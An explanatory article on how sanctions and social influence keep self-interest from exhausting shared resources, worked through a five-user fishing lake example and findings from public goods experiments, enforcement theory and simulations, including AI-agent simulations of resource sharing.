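# Sanctions and social influence as ways to keep self-interest from exhausting shared resources

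## Why individually sensible choices can exhaust a shared resource

Common-pool resources, such as fisheries, forests, pastures and groundwater basins, are stocks that many people can draw on. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (Li, Liu and Tu, 2026), a review of the formal models, defines them as resources where whatever one user takes is no longer there for the others and where keeping people out is prohibitively expensive. Many of these stocks regrow, so a group can live off them indefinitely if it shows restraint, which means taking no more than the resource can replace. Overuse means taking more than that.

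Someone who overuses the resource keeps all of the extra catch, while everybody shares the loss of stock. Economists, psychologists and, more recently, computer scientists have studied two remedies. A group can use sanctions, which penalize members who take too much. It can also rely on members to influence one another through example, expectation and approval.

### Five users and one lake

*Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) presents a simulation for testing AI language models, with rules simple enough to work through by hand. A lake holds at most 100 tons of fish, and five people fish it. They choose their catches at the same time, without knowing what the others will take. At the end of each season, the remaining fish double, up to the 100-ton limit.

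Suppose five people fish a lake that holds 100 tons of fish, and whatever they leave doubles by the next season. If each person takes 10 tons, the remaining 50 grow back to 100, and they can repeat this every season. If one person takes 20 while the others take 10, only 40 tons remain, and these grow to 80. To get the lake back to 100 within one season, the five must then leave 50, so they can take only 30, or 6 each. Over the two seasons, the overuser catches 26 tons, 6 more than under restraint, while each of the others catches 16, which is 4 less. The group as a whole catches 10 tons less.

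| Season 1 | Stock at start of season 2 | Catch in season 2 | Two-season total, each overuser | Two-season total, each other user | Group total | Stock at start of season 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take 10 | 100 | 10 each | – | 20 | 100 | 100 |
| One takes 20 | 80 | 6 each | 26 | 16 | 90 | 100 |
| Two take 20 | 60 | 2 each | 22 | 12 | 80 | 100 |
| All take 20 | 0 | none | 20 | – | 100 | 0 |

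Once one person overuses the lake, a second also gains 6 tons by doing so, landing 22 tons over the two seasons instead of 16. If all five reason this way, they empty the lake in one season. Their total catch of 100 tons equals what a restrained group lands in two seasons, so they fall behind only in the third, when the restrained group lands another 50 tons and the overusers have no fish left.

Assuming that all five cut their catch to 6 tons is generous. If they simply go back to 10 tons each after one bad season, the stock drops from 80 to 60 to 20 tons, and they fish it out in the fourth season. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes AI agents making this mistake. Four agents took 10 tons each and a fifth took 20, and then all five agreed on a limit of 10 each because this would leave 50 tons to double. That is correct for a full lake, but by the rules above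 theirs held only 80 tons. The 46 tons they took the next month were well over the 30 that would have let the stock recover.

### One owner and one of five

If one person owned the lake, taking one ton too many today would mean giving up two tons next season, because every ton left in a depleted lake becomes two. The owner would gain from taking the extra ton only if a ton next season were worth less than half a ton now. An owner who cares about the future therefore takes only 50 tons a season.

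Li and colleagues point out that even a rational sole owner may do best by selling off an entire resource if other investments pay more than the growth of the stock. An owner of fish that double every season has a strong reason to wait, but the owner of a forest that grows by 2 percent a year has much less reason to wait if they can earn 5 percent elsewhere.

The calculation changes for one of five users, even one as patient as the owner. The user still gains one ton today by taking the extra ton, but the two tons lost next season are split among all five, so the user loses 0.4 tons and the other four lose 1.6 between them. Taking the extra ton is therefore worthwhile even for someone who values next season's fish as highly as today's. Sharing also weakens the incentive to rebuild the stock, because a user who cuts back alone by 4 tons adds 8 tons to next season's stock but gets only 1.6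 of them.

Li and colleagues state the general result that each of N users feels only 1/N of the damage he or she does. The overuser's share of the loss falls to 0.2 tons with ten users and to 0.02 tons with a hundred. Self-interest does set some limit, since, as Piatti and colleagues note, even a purely selfish user who looks ahead must weigh this month's catch against later ones. But when five people share the lake, the limit that suits any one of them is well above the one that suits the group.

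Social scientists call this a social dilemma, in which each member gains by acting selfishly but all are worse off if everyone does. *Factors Influencing Cooperation in Commons Dilemmas* (Kopelman, Weber and Messick, 2002) defines it formally by three conditions, all of which the lake meets. The selfish choice gives the individual more whatever the others do (here, 6 tons more whether or not someone else overuses the lake). It harms the others (by 4 tons each), and the total harm to them (16 tons) is greater than the individual's gain. Groups can also manage shared resources badly for other reasons. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) reports that AI agents each serving a different user managed a common budget or calendar worse than one agent serving everybody, and attributes this mainly to poor coordination.

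### The public goods game

Much of the laboratory evidence comes from a simpler setting than a lake. In the public goods game, players put money into a pot that is multiplied and shared equally, whoever paid in. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, used groups of four and gave every player 20 tokens a round. The players decided simultaneously how many tokens to put into a common project and kept the rest. Each player's income for the round was

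income = 20 − own contribution + 0.4 × total contributions of the group.

The 0.4 is each person's share of the return on one token. CORE Econ, a publisher of open teaching materials in economics, explains that in the same game the project turns each token into 1.6 tokens, which four people share equally.

If none of the four players contributes, each ends the round with 20. If all four contribute everything, each ends with 0.4 × 80 = 32. If three contribute everything and one contributes nothing, the three get 24 each and the free rider gets 44. Whatever the others do, a player who puts a token into the pot gets back 0.4, a loss of 0.6, while the group as a whole gets 1.6. Fehr and Gächter write the general condition as 0 < a < 1 < na, where a is the return to each player from one token and n is the number of players. In any game that meets this condition, the individual's interest conflicts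 with the group's. Players who care only about money, and know that the others do too, should contribute nothing in any round.

The lake meets the same condition, with leaving fish as the contribution and overfishing as free riding. A user who leaves a ton in the water gives up 1 ton now, and each of the five users gains 0.4 tons next season, so a is 0.4 and na is 2.

The public goods game has no stock that can run down. Every round starts with a fresh 20 tokens, however selfishly the group behaved in the last one. A group whose contributions collapse in round three loses the surplus it could have made in that round, but it can start round four from the same position. The five on the lake cannot start again in this way. *The Great Fish War* (Levhari and Mirman, 1980) is an early formal treatment of this difference, modelling two participants whose catches both change the fish population they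 will draw on later. The public goods game is therefore good evidence on whether people contribute, punish and copy one another, but weaker evidence on whether a resource survives while they learn to do so.

### Hardin and Ostrom

The ecologist Garrett Hardin made the problem famous in 1968 with the essay "The Tragedy of the Commons". Hardin imagined herders on a pasture open to all. Each herder keeps adding animals, because the herder alone profits from each one while the whole group shares the damage from overgrazing. Li and colleagues trace the example to lectures by William Forster Lloyd in 1833 and note that Hardin argued by narrative, without a formal proof. By Hardin's argument, overuse could be prevented only if the state controlled the resource and forced users to hold back, or if a private owner held it and so bore the whole loss from overuse.

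Hardin's conclusion depends on the herders being unable to change the rules they live under. Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, tested that premise against cases from the field. Her research group screened more than 500 case studies and compared those that recorded enough about the users, their rules and the state of the resource. Of 25 irrigation systems that farmers ran themselves, 18 performed well. Of 44 groups of inshore fishers, 33 had informal rules about who could fish where and how, and 11 had no organisation. Scholars do not choose the places they study at random, so these figures do not show how often self-government succeeds, but they do show that it is possible without a private owner or a state manager. Ostrom also found that the prediction of overuse holds up fairly well where users are strangers and cannot talk to each other.

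Game theorists had already described one way for users to avoid exhausting a resource without outside help. If the same people meet season after season and care enough about later seasons, each can hold back because a single breach would end everyone's restraint for good, a strategy known as the grim trigger. Li and colleagues call it brittle because users may mistake a poor natural season for cheating and cause the collapse they feared. Ostrom's group found no case of harvesters using it. The groups that organised themselves successfully had rules on who could use the resource and how much they could take, and they monitored one another and penalised rule-breakers. In the farmer-run irrigation systems that Ostrom's colleagues later studied in Nepal, users also met and talked regularly.

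### Sanctions and social influence

A sanction is a material loss that someone deliberately imposes on a person for what that person did, such as a fine, a confiscated net or a withheld turn at the water. On the lake, overuse brings in 6 extra tons over two seasons, so a fine worth 7 tons that is sure to be imposed turns the gain into a loss. If the group catches only some overusers, the fine has to be proportionally larger. The fine works even on a user who cares nothing about the lake or the neighbours, provided that the user can compare the fine with the gain.

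Sanctions use up resources, so researchers distinguish what a group produces from its net welfare, which is what remains after subtracting what both punisher and punished lose through sanctions. Fehr and Gächter's players could pay to reduce another player's income, and nobody received the money either side lost. On the lake, one person's overuse deprives the group of 10 tons. If the five would lose the equivalent of more than 10 tons through the watching and penalties needed to prevent it, they would be better off tolerating the overuse.

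Social influence is a change in behaviour that results from what others do, say or approve, when nobody imposes a material cost. It works by changing what people believe others will do, whose example they copy and what they expect others to think of them. The payoffs stay the same, so the overuser would still end 6 tons ahead. In public goods games where a leader contributes first, for instance, the leader's contribution can shift what followers expect, as the literature review in *Leader-Selection Mechanisms and Matching Protocols in Public Goods Games* explains. The mechanism in *Cooperation without punishment* adds a few people who always contribute to a group, in the hope that the many who cooperate if enough others do will follow. Where such expectations settle, the group has a social norm, a shared rule of conduct that people follow because they think others follow it and expect them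 to do the same.

This is the main difference between the tools, and it determines which users each can sway. Overuse yields the same 6 tons whether or not a neighbour overuses, so news that the neighbours are holding back gives a purely selfish user no reason to join them. Influence works only on people who care about something besides their own catch, such as fairness or their standing in the group, or who expect their own conduct to affect what others do next. It can also spread overuse, because people may copy a successful overuser. In *Influential Individuals can Promote Prosocial Practices in Heterogeneous Societies*, Crabtree, Wren and colleagues (2024) compared influence with monitoring and despotic leadership in an agent-based model, a simulation of many individuals who follow set rules. They favour influence only as long as influential people use it for the public good.

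Informal sanctions such as disapproval, gossip and exclusion fall between sanctions and social influence. Fehr and Gächter quote an account of British mining communities during the 1984 strike, where people shunned supporters of the "scab union", boycotted shops and cinemas, and expelled strike-breakers from football teams, bands and choirs. A boycott can ruin a shopkeeper, while losing a place in the choir costs no money, but the same neighbours did both for the same reason. An observer in the village could hardly tell whether financial harm or social exclusion kept other miners on strike. In a laboratory or a simulation, researchers can allow one and forbid the other.

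## How sanctions change the calculation, and what they cost

When a group notices only some of the overuse on the lake, a selfish user compares the gain with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If g is the gain, p the chance and F the fine, overuse stops paying once

p × F > g.

In the five-user example, g is 6 tons. The fine has to exceed 6 / 0.9, or about 6.7 tons, if the group detects overuse 90 percent of the time, and 15 tons if it detects overuse 40 percent of the time.

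Mistaken verdicts raise the fine needed to deter overuse. Polinsky and Shavell (2005) point out in *The Theory of Public Enforcement of Law* that fining the innocent weakens deterrence just as clearing the guilty does, because people who show restraint may be fined anyway. Suppose a warden inspects 90 percent of catches and, among those inspected, wrongly clears one overuser in ten and fines one restrained user in ten. Overuse then raises the chance of a fine by only 0.9 × 0.8, or 72 percentage points, so the fine has to exceed 8.3 tons.

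The fine also has to grow with the offence. Suppose the group detects all overuse and fines each offender a flat 7 tons. A user who takes 20 tons gains 6 and pays 7. A user who takes 30 tons leaves the lake with 30, which grow to 60 and allow a catch of only 2 tons each in the second season. That user still lands 12 tons more than under restraint, and is 5 tons ahead after paying the fine. A charge for each extra ton removes this advantage.

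A group seldom knows how much each member gains from overuse, so Polinsky and Shavell base the fine on the harm, divided by the chance of detection. When one member overuses, the other four lose 16 tons in all, so with 40 percent detection the fine would be 40 tons. This also deters people who would gain more than 6 tons but less than 16. Someone who needs the fish badly enough to value them at more than 16 tons would take them and risk the fine, and in this theory that is the right outcome.

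### Policing a larger group

Crabtree and colleagues derive the same condition for a public goods game with N players and a pot that grows by a factor M. A contributor gives up 1 unit and gets M/N of it back. A person who contributes nothing keeps the unit but runs a risk p(N) of a check, which leads to a fine F. A selfish person therefore does better by contributing if

M/N + p(N)F > 1.

In Fehr and Gächter's game, M is 1.6 and N is 4, so M/N is 0.4 and the expected fine, p(N)F, must exceed 0.6. M/N is also 0.4 on the lake, so the expected fine must exceed 0.6 tons for each extra ton taken, or the 6 tons above for 10 extra tons.

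Crabtree and colleagues write the chance of a check as p(N) because they assume it falls as the group grows. Suppose a group can make two checks a round. In a group of 4, each person faces a 50 percent chance of a check, and a fine above 1.2 units is enough. In a group of 100, the chance is 2 percent and M/N falls to 0.016, so the fine has to exceed 49 units. Most of that increase comes from less frequent checks, since the expected fine only has to rise from 0.6 to 0.98. A large group can keep p(N) up, but it has to pay for more monitors.

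F can stand for shame or disapproval as well as money, because a fine and a scolding have the same effect in the inequality if the target dislikes them equally. People who care about others also need a smaller penalty to contribute. In the four-player game, a token in the pot earns the other three players a total of 1.2, so a player who values the others' income more than half as much as his or her own would contribute without any threat.

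### High fines and rare checks

Since only the product of p and F matters to a user who goes by averages, a group can choose between many checks with a modest fine and few checks with a heavy one. Suppose checking one user's catch takes work worth 1 ton of fish and always reveals overuse. The group can then deter the five users in any of these ways:

| Share of catches checked | Fine has to exceed | Cost of checks per season |
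|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.7 tons | 4.5 tons |
| 40% | 15 tons | 2 tons |
| 10% | 60 tons | 0.5 tons |
| 1% | 600 tons | 0.05 tons |

Over two seasons, checking 90 percent of catches uses up 9 tons, almost as much as the 10 tons that the group loses if one person overuses the lake. Checking 1 percent uses up almost nothing. In *Crime and Punishment* (1974, first published in 1968), the economist Gary Becker concluded more generally that society saves by checking rarely and fining heavily, because police, judges and juries use up labour, whereas a fine only moves money from one person to another. Polinsky and Shavell prove that in the simplest case the best fine is everything the offender owns, because the authority could raise any lower fine, check less often and deter the same people for less money.

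The most obvious limit on a fine is the offender's wealth. Nobody on the lake can pay a fine of 600 tons. If each user owns the equivalent of 40 tons, the group has to check at least 15 percent of catches for the fine to deter overfishing.

The argument also depends on how people feel about risk. If offenders dislike risk, a small chance of a ruinous penalty deters them more than the average loss would suggest, and Becker took this as a further reason for rare checks. Polinsky and Shavell count the burden of bearing that risk as a loss to society, and conclude that the best fine for risk-averse offenders is generally below the maximum. Offenders who like risk respond more to the chance of punishment than to its size, so rare checks are a poor way to deter them. Becker cites studies of seven felonies in the United States in which the chance of conviction usually had a larger effect than the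 severity of punishment. If that holds for fishers, adding a second patrol boat would deter them more than doubling the fine.

Very harsh penalties can also lower the chance of punishment, because juries may refuse to convict and offenders may work harder to hide. In a fishing village, the jury would be the offender's neighbours, who may well overlook an extra netful rather than take someone's boat. A warden on patrol sees small offences as easily as large ones. Polinsky and Shavell show that if the same patrol has to deter both, fines should rise with the harm and reach the maximum only for the worst offences.

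### Fines that change hands and punishments that destroy

Becker argues for high fines because they are transfers. If the overuser hands 15 tons to the other four, each gets 3.75 tons, almost the 4 tons that each lost to the overuse. The group as a whole loses only what it spends on checking and collecting. Polinsky and Shavell would add the collection cost to the fine, so that the offender bears it.

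Most other punishments destroy value. Becker measures this with a coefficient b, the loss to society per unit of loss to the offender. It is about zero for fines and above one for prison, where the prisoner loses earnings and freedom and the public also pays for the guards.

Punishment between neighbours often works like prison in this respect. Suppose that one user can destroy 3 tons' worth of another's gear for every 1 ton's worth of effort and risk. A punisher who destroys 15 tons' worth of gear then loses 5 tons, so the group loses 20 tons in total, twice the 10 tons it lost from the overuse. Each case of overuse that the threat prevents saves 10 tons, so the group gains only if the threat prevents more than two cases for every time that someone carries it out.

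Becker's trade of a lower chance of punishment for a heavier penalty does not by itself reduce this loss. If an offender has a 40 percent chance of losing 15 tons, and the punisher gives up 5 tons to impose that penalty, each act of overuse leads to the destruction of 8 tons on average. With a 10 percent chance of losing 60 tons, the punisher gives up 20, so the group loses 80 and the average is again 8. The group needs fewer checks, but it reduces the destruction only if fewer people offend.

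### Who imposes the sanction

Peers can find out who did harm with the least effort. Polinsky and Shavell explain that private lawsuits suit breaches of contract because the victim already knows who did the harm. Fishers who can see one another's boats have the same advantage. But peers who punish bear the burden personally and may face revenge, and they sometimes punish people who contribute.

A group can instead pay for enforcement in advance, as when villagers hire a guard. Sigmund, De Silva and colleagues (2011) call this pool punishment in *Social learning promotes institutions for governing the commons*. They cite Ostrom's cases of users who financed their own enforcement on mountain meadows, irrigation systems and inshore fisheries. The group has to pay the guard even in a season when nobody breaks a rule.

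A central authority becomes useful when victims cannot tell who harmed them. The state could offer a reward to anyone who finds the offender, but Polinsky and Shavell warn that too many people might then join the search, just as too many boats may fish a common pool. Private enforcers would also have little reason to build shared records such as fingerprint files, and the state seldom wants them to use force. A central authority can also lack information. In Crabtree and colleagues' account, a planner deciding how much each person should contribute does not know what each person has or needs, and people gain by hiding their resources and exaggerating their needs.

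Of all sanctions, exclusion comes closest to simply transferring the overuser's loss to the rest of the group. If the group bans an overuser from a full lake for one season, the overuser loses 10 tons and the other four can catch 12.5 tons each instead of 10. A one-season ban deters overuse that would gain 6 tons if the chance of detection is above 60 percent, and a two-season ban does so if it is above 30 percent. A ban works only if the group can keep the person out, which is easy at a single irrigation gate but hard along a long shoreline.

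### Second-order free riding

When one user punishes an overuser, the other restrained users benefit too. Suppose a user gives up 5 tons to punish an overuser and so prevents one later case of overuse. That saves each of the four restrained users 4 tons, so the punisher ends up 1 ton worse off while the other three each end up 4 tons better off. Benefiting from sanctions while leaving others to carry them out is called second-order free riding. Purely selfish users would all wait for somebody else to punish, so overusers would face no threat of sanctions.

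The group could punish people who fail to punish, but this also takes resources, so it creates third-order free riders, and the same problem recurs at every further level. Sigmund and colleagues also point out that while everyone contributes, nobody has any reason to punish, so people who never would look just like those who would. The number of people who would never punish can then grow by chance until overusers return and go unpunished.

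#### Metanorms

The political scientist Robert Axelrod proposed in 1986 that groups sustain norms through metanorms, under which members punish both those who break a rule and those who see a breach and let it pass. In Axelrod's game, a defector gains 3 points and every other player loses 1. A player who sees this can give up 2 points to make the defector lose 9, and a third player who notices a failure to punish can do the same to the player who let the defection pass. Defecting leaves a player better off on average only if the chance of being punished is below one in three. For letting a defection pass, the threshold is two in nine.

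Axelrod let every player see every other. Galán, Łatek and Rizi (2011), in *Axelrod's Metanorm Games on Networks*, placed 50 simulated players on networks where they could observe only their neighbours, and had them copy successful neighbours over 50,000 generations. They tried 6,000 networks. For 95 percent of the time in one example network, almost everyone defected and almost nobody punished, while in another the norm was in force 95 percent of the time.

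The difference depended largely on the number of triangles in the network, because a player can penalise someone for not punishing a defector only if linked to both. More triangles helped the norm, but adding links without adding triangles hurt it. Each new neighbour is another person to punish, which takes 2 points from the punisher, and only a shared neighbour can check whether the punishment happened. This result implies that metanorms should work in a village where everyone's friends know each other and fail among strangers who meet in pairs.

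Axelrod's metanorms game moves the free-rider problem up one level, from punishing defectors to punishing people who fail to punish them, and then assumes away this third-order free riding. Each player has a single trait, vengefulness, which sets both the chance of punishing a defector and the chance of punishing someone who ignored a defection. The model therefore doesn't let players punish defectors while sparing those who ignore them, although a selfish player would want to, because no one penalises that omission.

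#### Punishing only in numbers

*Coordinated Punishment of Defectors Sustains Cooperation and Can Proliferate When Rare* (Boyd, Gintis and Bowles, 2010) starts from the observation that people in small societies rarely punish alone. They gossip first, and act if enough others agree. In the model, members of groups of 18 can first signal, at some loss to themselves, that they are willing to punish. Those who signalled then punish only if enough others signalled too. Punishers also lose less when they act together. Four punishers lose a quarter as much in total as a lone punisher would, and each loses a sixteenth, because the model assumes that an outnumbered target can hardly hit back.

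The quorum gives some punishers a selfish reason to take part. In a group with exactly enough punishers, each knows that if they drop out, nobody punishes and cooperation ends. In a larger coalition, any one member could drop out and lose nothing, and in a smaller one, the signal is wasted. In the model, the number of punishers settles where these gains and losses balance. If it falls, more groups have exactly a quorum, punishers benefit more from punishing, and their number recovers.

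Members who cooperate but never punish, known as second-order free riders, can therefore live alongside the punishers without driving them out or causing cooperation to collapse. With a quorum of four out of 18, groups achieved about two thirds of the gains from cooperation that higher quorums allow.

The result holds only if signals are costly enough that nobody gains by announcing a willingness to punish and then failing to do it. If punishment did not become less costly as more people joined in, a much larger share of the population would have to be punishers to sustain the arrangement. Punishers also die out when they are rare and group members are unrelated. They spread from small numbers only when group members are slightly related, at a level that Boyd and colleagues take from data on foraging peoples, and when cooperation brings benefits of four times its cost with a quorum of four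 or fewer. The quorum comes close to removing the problem for a group that already has a core of willing punishers, but it does less to explain how that core forms.

#### Paying into a pool in advance

Sigmund and colleagues compare peers who punish after the fact with members who pay into a punishment pool beforehand. In their main example, each player in a group of five can contribute 1 unit, which triples and goes to the other four in equal shares. If all contribute, each gains 2 units. A peer punisher pays 0.7 to fine each defector 0.7. A pool punisher pays 0.7 before the game starts, and each defector loses 0.7 for every pool punisher in the group. Players can also stay out and earn 1 unit on their own. Over time, players copy whoever earns more.

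Paying in advance makes second-order free riders visible, because the group can see who has not paid even when nobody has broken any other rule. If the pool fines these people too, four pool punishers impose a fine of 2.8 on a member who tries to save the 0.7 payment. Pool punishers then take over, and the arrangement is very stable. If the pool fines only those who withhold their contribution to the common project, peer punishers make up about 95 percent of a population of 100 in the long run. This arrangement is less stable, because members who do not punish occasionally spread, defectors follow, and cooperation has to start again.

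The stability is expensive. When there are no defectors, peer punishers earn 2 units each and pool punishers earn 1.3. The pool takes 0.7 of the 1 unit that cooperators gain over people who stay out, every round, even when there is no one to punish. But it ends the endless regress of punishing those who don't punish, because the pool also punishes people who don't pay for enforcement. A compulsory tax that pays for the police works in the same way.

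Sigmund and colleagues do not model how a pool is set up or who ensures that its managers use the money as intended. Their results also depend on people being free to stay out, since neither form of punishment takes hold if everyone has to take part. *A Narrow Road to Cooperation* (Boyd and Mathew 2007) explains why, using an earlier model with the same option. When participation is compulsory, punishers may eventually displace defectors, but this takes so long that most of the time there is neither punishment nor cooperation. When people can stay out, they leave a failing project because they do better working alone than being exploited. Once most have left, a few contributors who find each other do better than the loners, and punishers get another chance to establish themselves. Fishers who have other work can leave in this way, but a village that depends on one lake cannot.

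#### Punishing harder where most people cooperate

A more recent proposal is to reduce the cost of enforcement by choosing where to use it. *Context-sensitive norm enforcement reduces sanctioning costs in spatial public goods games* (Lee, Cleveland and Szolnoki, 2025) simulates players on a grid who play in overlapping groups of five and copy neighbours who earn more. Some punishers always impose the same fine. Others double both the fine and their own cost in any group where at least half the members cooperate. These context-sensitive punishers spend little in areas full of defectors, where a player who started cooperating would soon defect again, and more along the borders between cooperators and defectors, where a new cooperator joins a majority.

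With the cost of punishing held at 0.4, defectors stopped dominating the population once the basic fine reached 0.46. When Lee and colleagues reversed the rule, so that punishers doubled the fine where cooperators were in the minority, the fine had to reach 0.54. They present the 15 percent difference as a saving over uniform enforcement, but it is a saving over the reversed rule, and both simulations also included uniform punishers. Better evidence that the original rule beats uniform punishment is that context-sensitive punishers grew to about 80 percent of the population when the fine was just above 0.46.

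Second-order free riders, who cooperate but never punish, still survived. In one run, the defectors disappeared and 7.5 percent of the remaining players were second-order free riders. With no defectors left to punish, they earned exactly as much as the punishers, so no difference in payoffs limited their number. When punishing took a lot from the punisher's payoff (0.9 for each target) and cooperation was rewarding enough to survive without punishment, punishers of both kinds fell to under 5 percent of the population and nearly half of the players kept defecting.

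## What experiments with people show about punishment

Experiments can test whether people leave punishment to others, as purely selfish users would. In 1992, Ostrom and two colleagues let players fine one another in a common-pool game. But because the same people played together for an unknown number of rounds and could build reputations, even a selfish player could have gained from punishing, as Fehr and Gächter point out.

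### Paying to punish free riders

Fehr and Gächter designed their own experiment to remove such gains. Early in 1996, 112 students in Zurich played the four-person public goods game for ten rounds with a punishment stage and ten rounds without. Some kept the same three partners throughout. For the others, a computer drew new groups every round, and the chance of meeting the same three people in the next round was below 0.05 percent.

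In the punishment stage, players saw what each of the others had contributed and could assign each of them up to ten points. Every point took away a tenth of the target's income for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five cost 9 and ten cost 30. Players never learned who had punished them, and the screen listed the others in a new order each round, so nobody could follow one person's record.

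In the earlier round, three players contribute everything and the fourth nothing, leaving the free rider with 44 tokens and the others with 24 each. If each of the three pays 2 tokens to assign 2 points, the free rider loses 60 percent of the 44 and ends with 17.6, far less than the 32 they would have earned by contributing. The punishers end with 22 each. The group now holds 83.6 tokens, barely more than the 80 it would have held if nobody had contributed.

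Players who cared only about money would never pay for this in the last round, or against people they did not expect to meet again. If all the players knew this about one another, they would ignore the threat and contribute nothing. The students contributed a great deal:

| Average contribution, out of 20 tokens | All rounds, no punishment | All rounds, punishment | Last round, no punishment | Last round, punishment |
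|---|---|---|---|---|
| New group every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same group throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Contributions jumped or fell as soon as a session switched from one version of the game to the other. After a switch to punishment, they rose before anyone had punished anybody, so the threat alone had an effect.

Players aimed most of their punishment at people who gave less than the rest. In groups that stayed together, someone who contributed 14 to 20 tokens less than the others' average received 6.8 punishment points, enough to remove about two thirds of a round's income. On 125 occasions, players in these groups punished someone who had held tokens back. In 89 percent of these cases, the target gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average.

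Groups that kept the same members settled on a common standard. In their last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of players contributed all their tokens. In groups whose members changed every round, the most common contribution was 15 tokens, and only 14 percent of players chose it.

In a 2002 follow-up, the same two economists ensured that no two players met more than once. Again, cooperation was high with punishment and broke down without it. They attributed the punishment to anger at free riders, which would explain why people pay to punish when they have nothing to gain.

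### What punishment costs the group

Higher contributions do not always raise a group's net welfare. In the first rounds, Fehr and Gächter's groups earned less with punishment than without it. Groups that stayed together earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, and about 20 percent more in the last round. Groups whose members changed every round earned more with it only in the last two rounds, and about 10 percent more in the final one.

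This pattern suggests that punishment takes time to benefit a group. Simon Gächter, Elke Renner and Martin Sefton tested the idea in 2008 with 207 people who played in groups of three, some for 10 rounds and others for 50. Each token in the pot earned 0.5 tokens for every member, and a player could spend one token to take three from someone else. Yong (2008) reports in *Why punishment is worth it in the end* that the option to punish raised contributions by 3.6 tokens in the short game and 9.6 in the long one. It lowered earnings by 4.7 tokens a round in the short game but raised them by about 3 in the long one.

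These figures allow a rough estimate of how many tokens punishment used up. When everyone in a group of three contributes one more token, each gains half a token. In the short game, players contributed 3.6 more tokens each, which should have raised their earnings by 1.8. They earned 4.7 less instead, which implies that punishment used up about 6.5 tokens per player per round. In the long game, the extra contributions added 4.8 tokens to each player's earnings, and punishment used up only about 1.8.

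Players who knew they had 50 rounds to play also contributed more and punished less harshly in the first ten rounds than players in the short game. Average earnings fell sharply in the fiftieth round, when players had no later rounds to protect. Fishers who expect to share a lake for decades are in the same position as players in the long game, until they are about to sell their boats.

Dreber, Rand and colleagues (2008) reached a bleaker conclusion in *Winners don't punish*. They had 104 students from around Boston play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a two-player social dilemma, with a 75 percent chance of another round after each one. A player could give up 1 unit so that the other gained 2 (3 in another version), or take 1 unit from the other. Some players could also pay 1 unit to make the other lose 4.

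With this third option, cooperation rose from 21 to 52 percent of choices in the first version and from 43 to 60 percent in the second. Average earnings did not change significantly in either. The top earners tended never to punish. When the other player defected, they usually defected in return, while the lowest earners paid to punish. Luck in meeting cooperative partners therefore does not fully explain the top earners' success.

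The advice never to punish applies poorly to a shared resource. A player in a pair who defects in return hurts only the defector, but a lake user who answers overuse with overuse also takes fish from the three neighbours who showed restraint. The group therefore lacks the inexpensive reply that worked for Dreber and colleagues' winners. Their finding on average earnings is harder to dismiss, because they reviewed earlier experiments, most of them with groups, and found only one in which punishment had raised the average payoff.

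### Punishing contributors and hitting back

Fehr and Gächter noticed that some players punished people who had contributed more than average, and suggested error, spite or revenge as reasons. This mattered little in Zurich, but Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran nearly the same game with 1,120 students in 16 cities and found that such punishment could determine the outcome. They define antisocial punishment as punishing someone who contributed at least as much as the punisher.

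Students punished free riders in all 16 cities, with fairly small differences between them. Antisocial punishment, in which students punished generous players, varied far more. It was rarest in Boston and Melbourne and most common in Muscat and Athens, and in some cities students punished generous players as hard as free riders. When students could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 29 percent of the tokens in the least cooperative city to 90 percent in the most cooperative. Punished low contributors gave significantly more in the next round in only 11 of the 16 cities. Contributing more does little to protect a player from punishment if the other players also punish generosity.

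Herrmann and colleagues found more antisocial punishment in countries where people condemn tax evasion and similar conduct less strongly and where the rule of law is weaker. This correlation comes from 16 groups of students, and many other differences between countries could also produce it.

Herrmann and colleagues favoured revenge as the explanation for antisocial punishment, because players who were punished more in one round punished generous players more in the next. Researchers have since disputed this explanation. *Punishment Strategies across Societies* (2021) tested the link in each city separately. Among the eight cities with much antisocial punishment, the link was statistically significant only in Samara and Seoul. In a further experiment with 192 students in Haifa, players who never met the same person twice, and so could not take revenge on whoever had punished them, punished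 cooperators about as much as players in fixed groups did.

The Haifa researchers then sorted players by whom they punished. In Boston, 45 percent punished only those who gave less than they did, and 10 percent punished both those who gave less and those who gave more. In Athens, the shares were 10 and 55 percent. Most players who punished generosity also punished free riding, as if enforcing their own contribution as the norm.

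A comparison of four countries suggests that expectations are a further cause. Weber, Beranek and colleagues (2021), in *The Behavioural Mechanisms of Voluntary Cooperation in WEIRD and Non-WEIRD Societies*, had people in the United States, Britain, Morocco and Turkey play the game only once, so no one could take revenge in a later round. Antisocial punishment was similar in all four countries, as was the share of conditional cooperators, people who contribute if enough others do. Americans and Britons contributed more than Moroccans and Turks, expected the other players to contribute more, and were more likely to expect free riders to be punished.

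Retaliation can undo the benefit of punishment even where people punish the right targets. In *Motivations behind Peer-to-Peer (Counter-)Punishment in Public Goods Games*, Kamei and Tabero (2025) had 336 University of York students play 15 rounds, either alone or in teams of three that decided together. After the usual punishment stage, anyone who had been punished could immediately retaliate against their punishers. In both stages, each point spent took 3 from the target.

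Punishment raised average contributions and earnings slightly, but neither increase was significant. Players punished those who had contributed less than average about five times as heavily as they punished everyone else. But those who punished low contributors suffered about as much retaliation as those who punished generous players. With only 10 or 12 groups in each version of the game, the experiment may have been too small to detect a modest benefit.

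Kamei and Tabero could see why people punished from the teams' chat messages. Teams mostly punished low contributors, often out of anger, and they retaliated because being punished had made them angry. Fehr and Gächter had argued that anger makes the threat of punishment believable. Anger also makes punishing others dangerous if the target can retaliate.

In all of these experiments, players could see exactly what the others had contributed. Ambrus and Greiner (2011) compared this with a game in which players saw contributions imperfectly. With accurate information, harsher punishment led to higher contributions and higher average earnings after the costs of punishment. With imperfect information, ordinary punishment lowered earnings even in a long game, and very severe punishment only brought them back to roughly the level of a game without punishment. A fishery is closer to the accurate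 condition when boats land their catch at one quay than when they land at night along a long shore.

### One game in 360 versions

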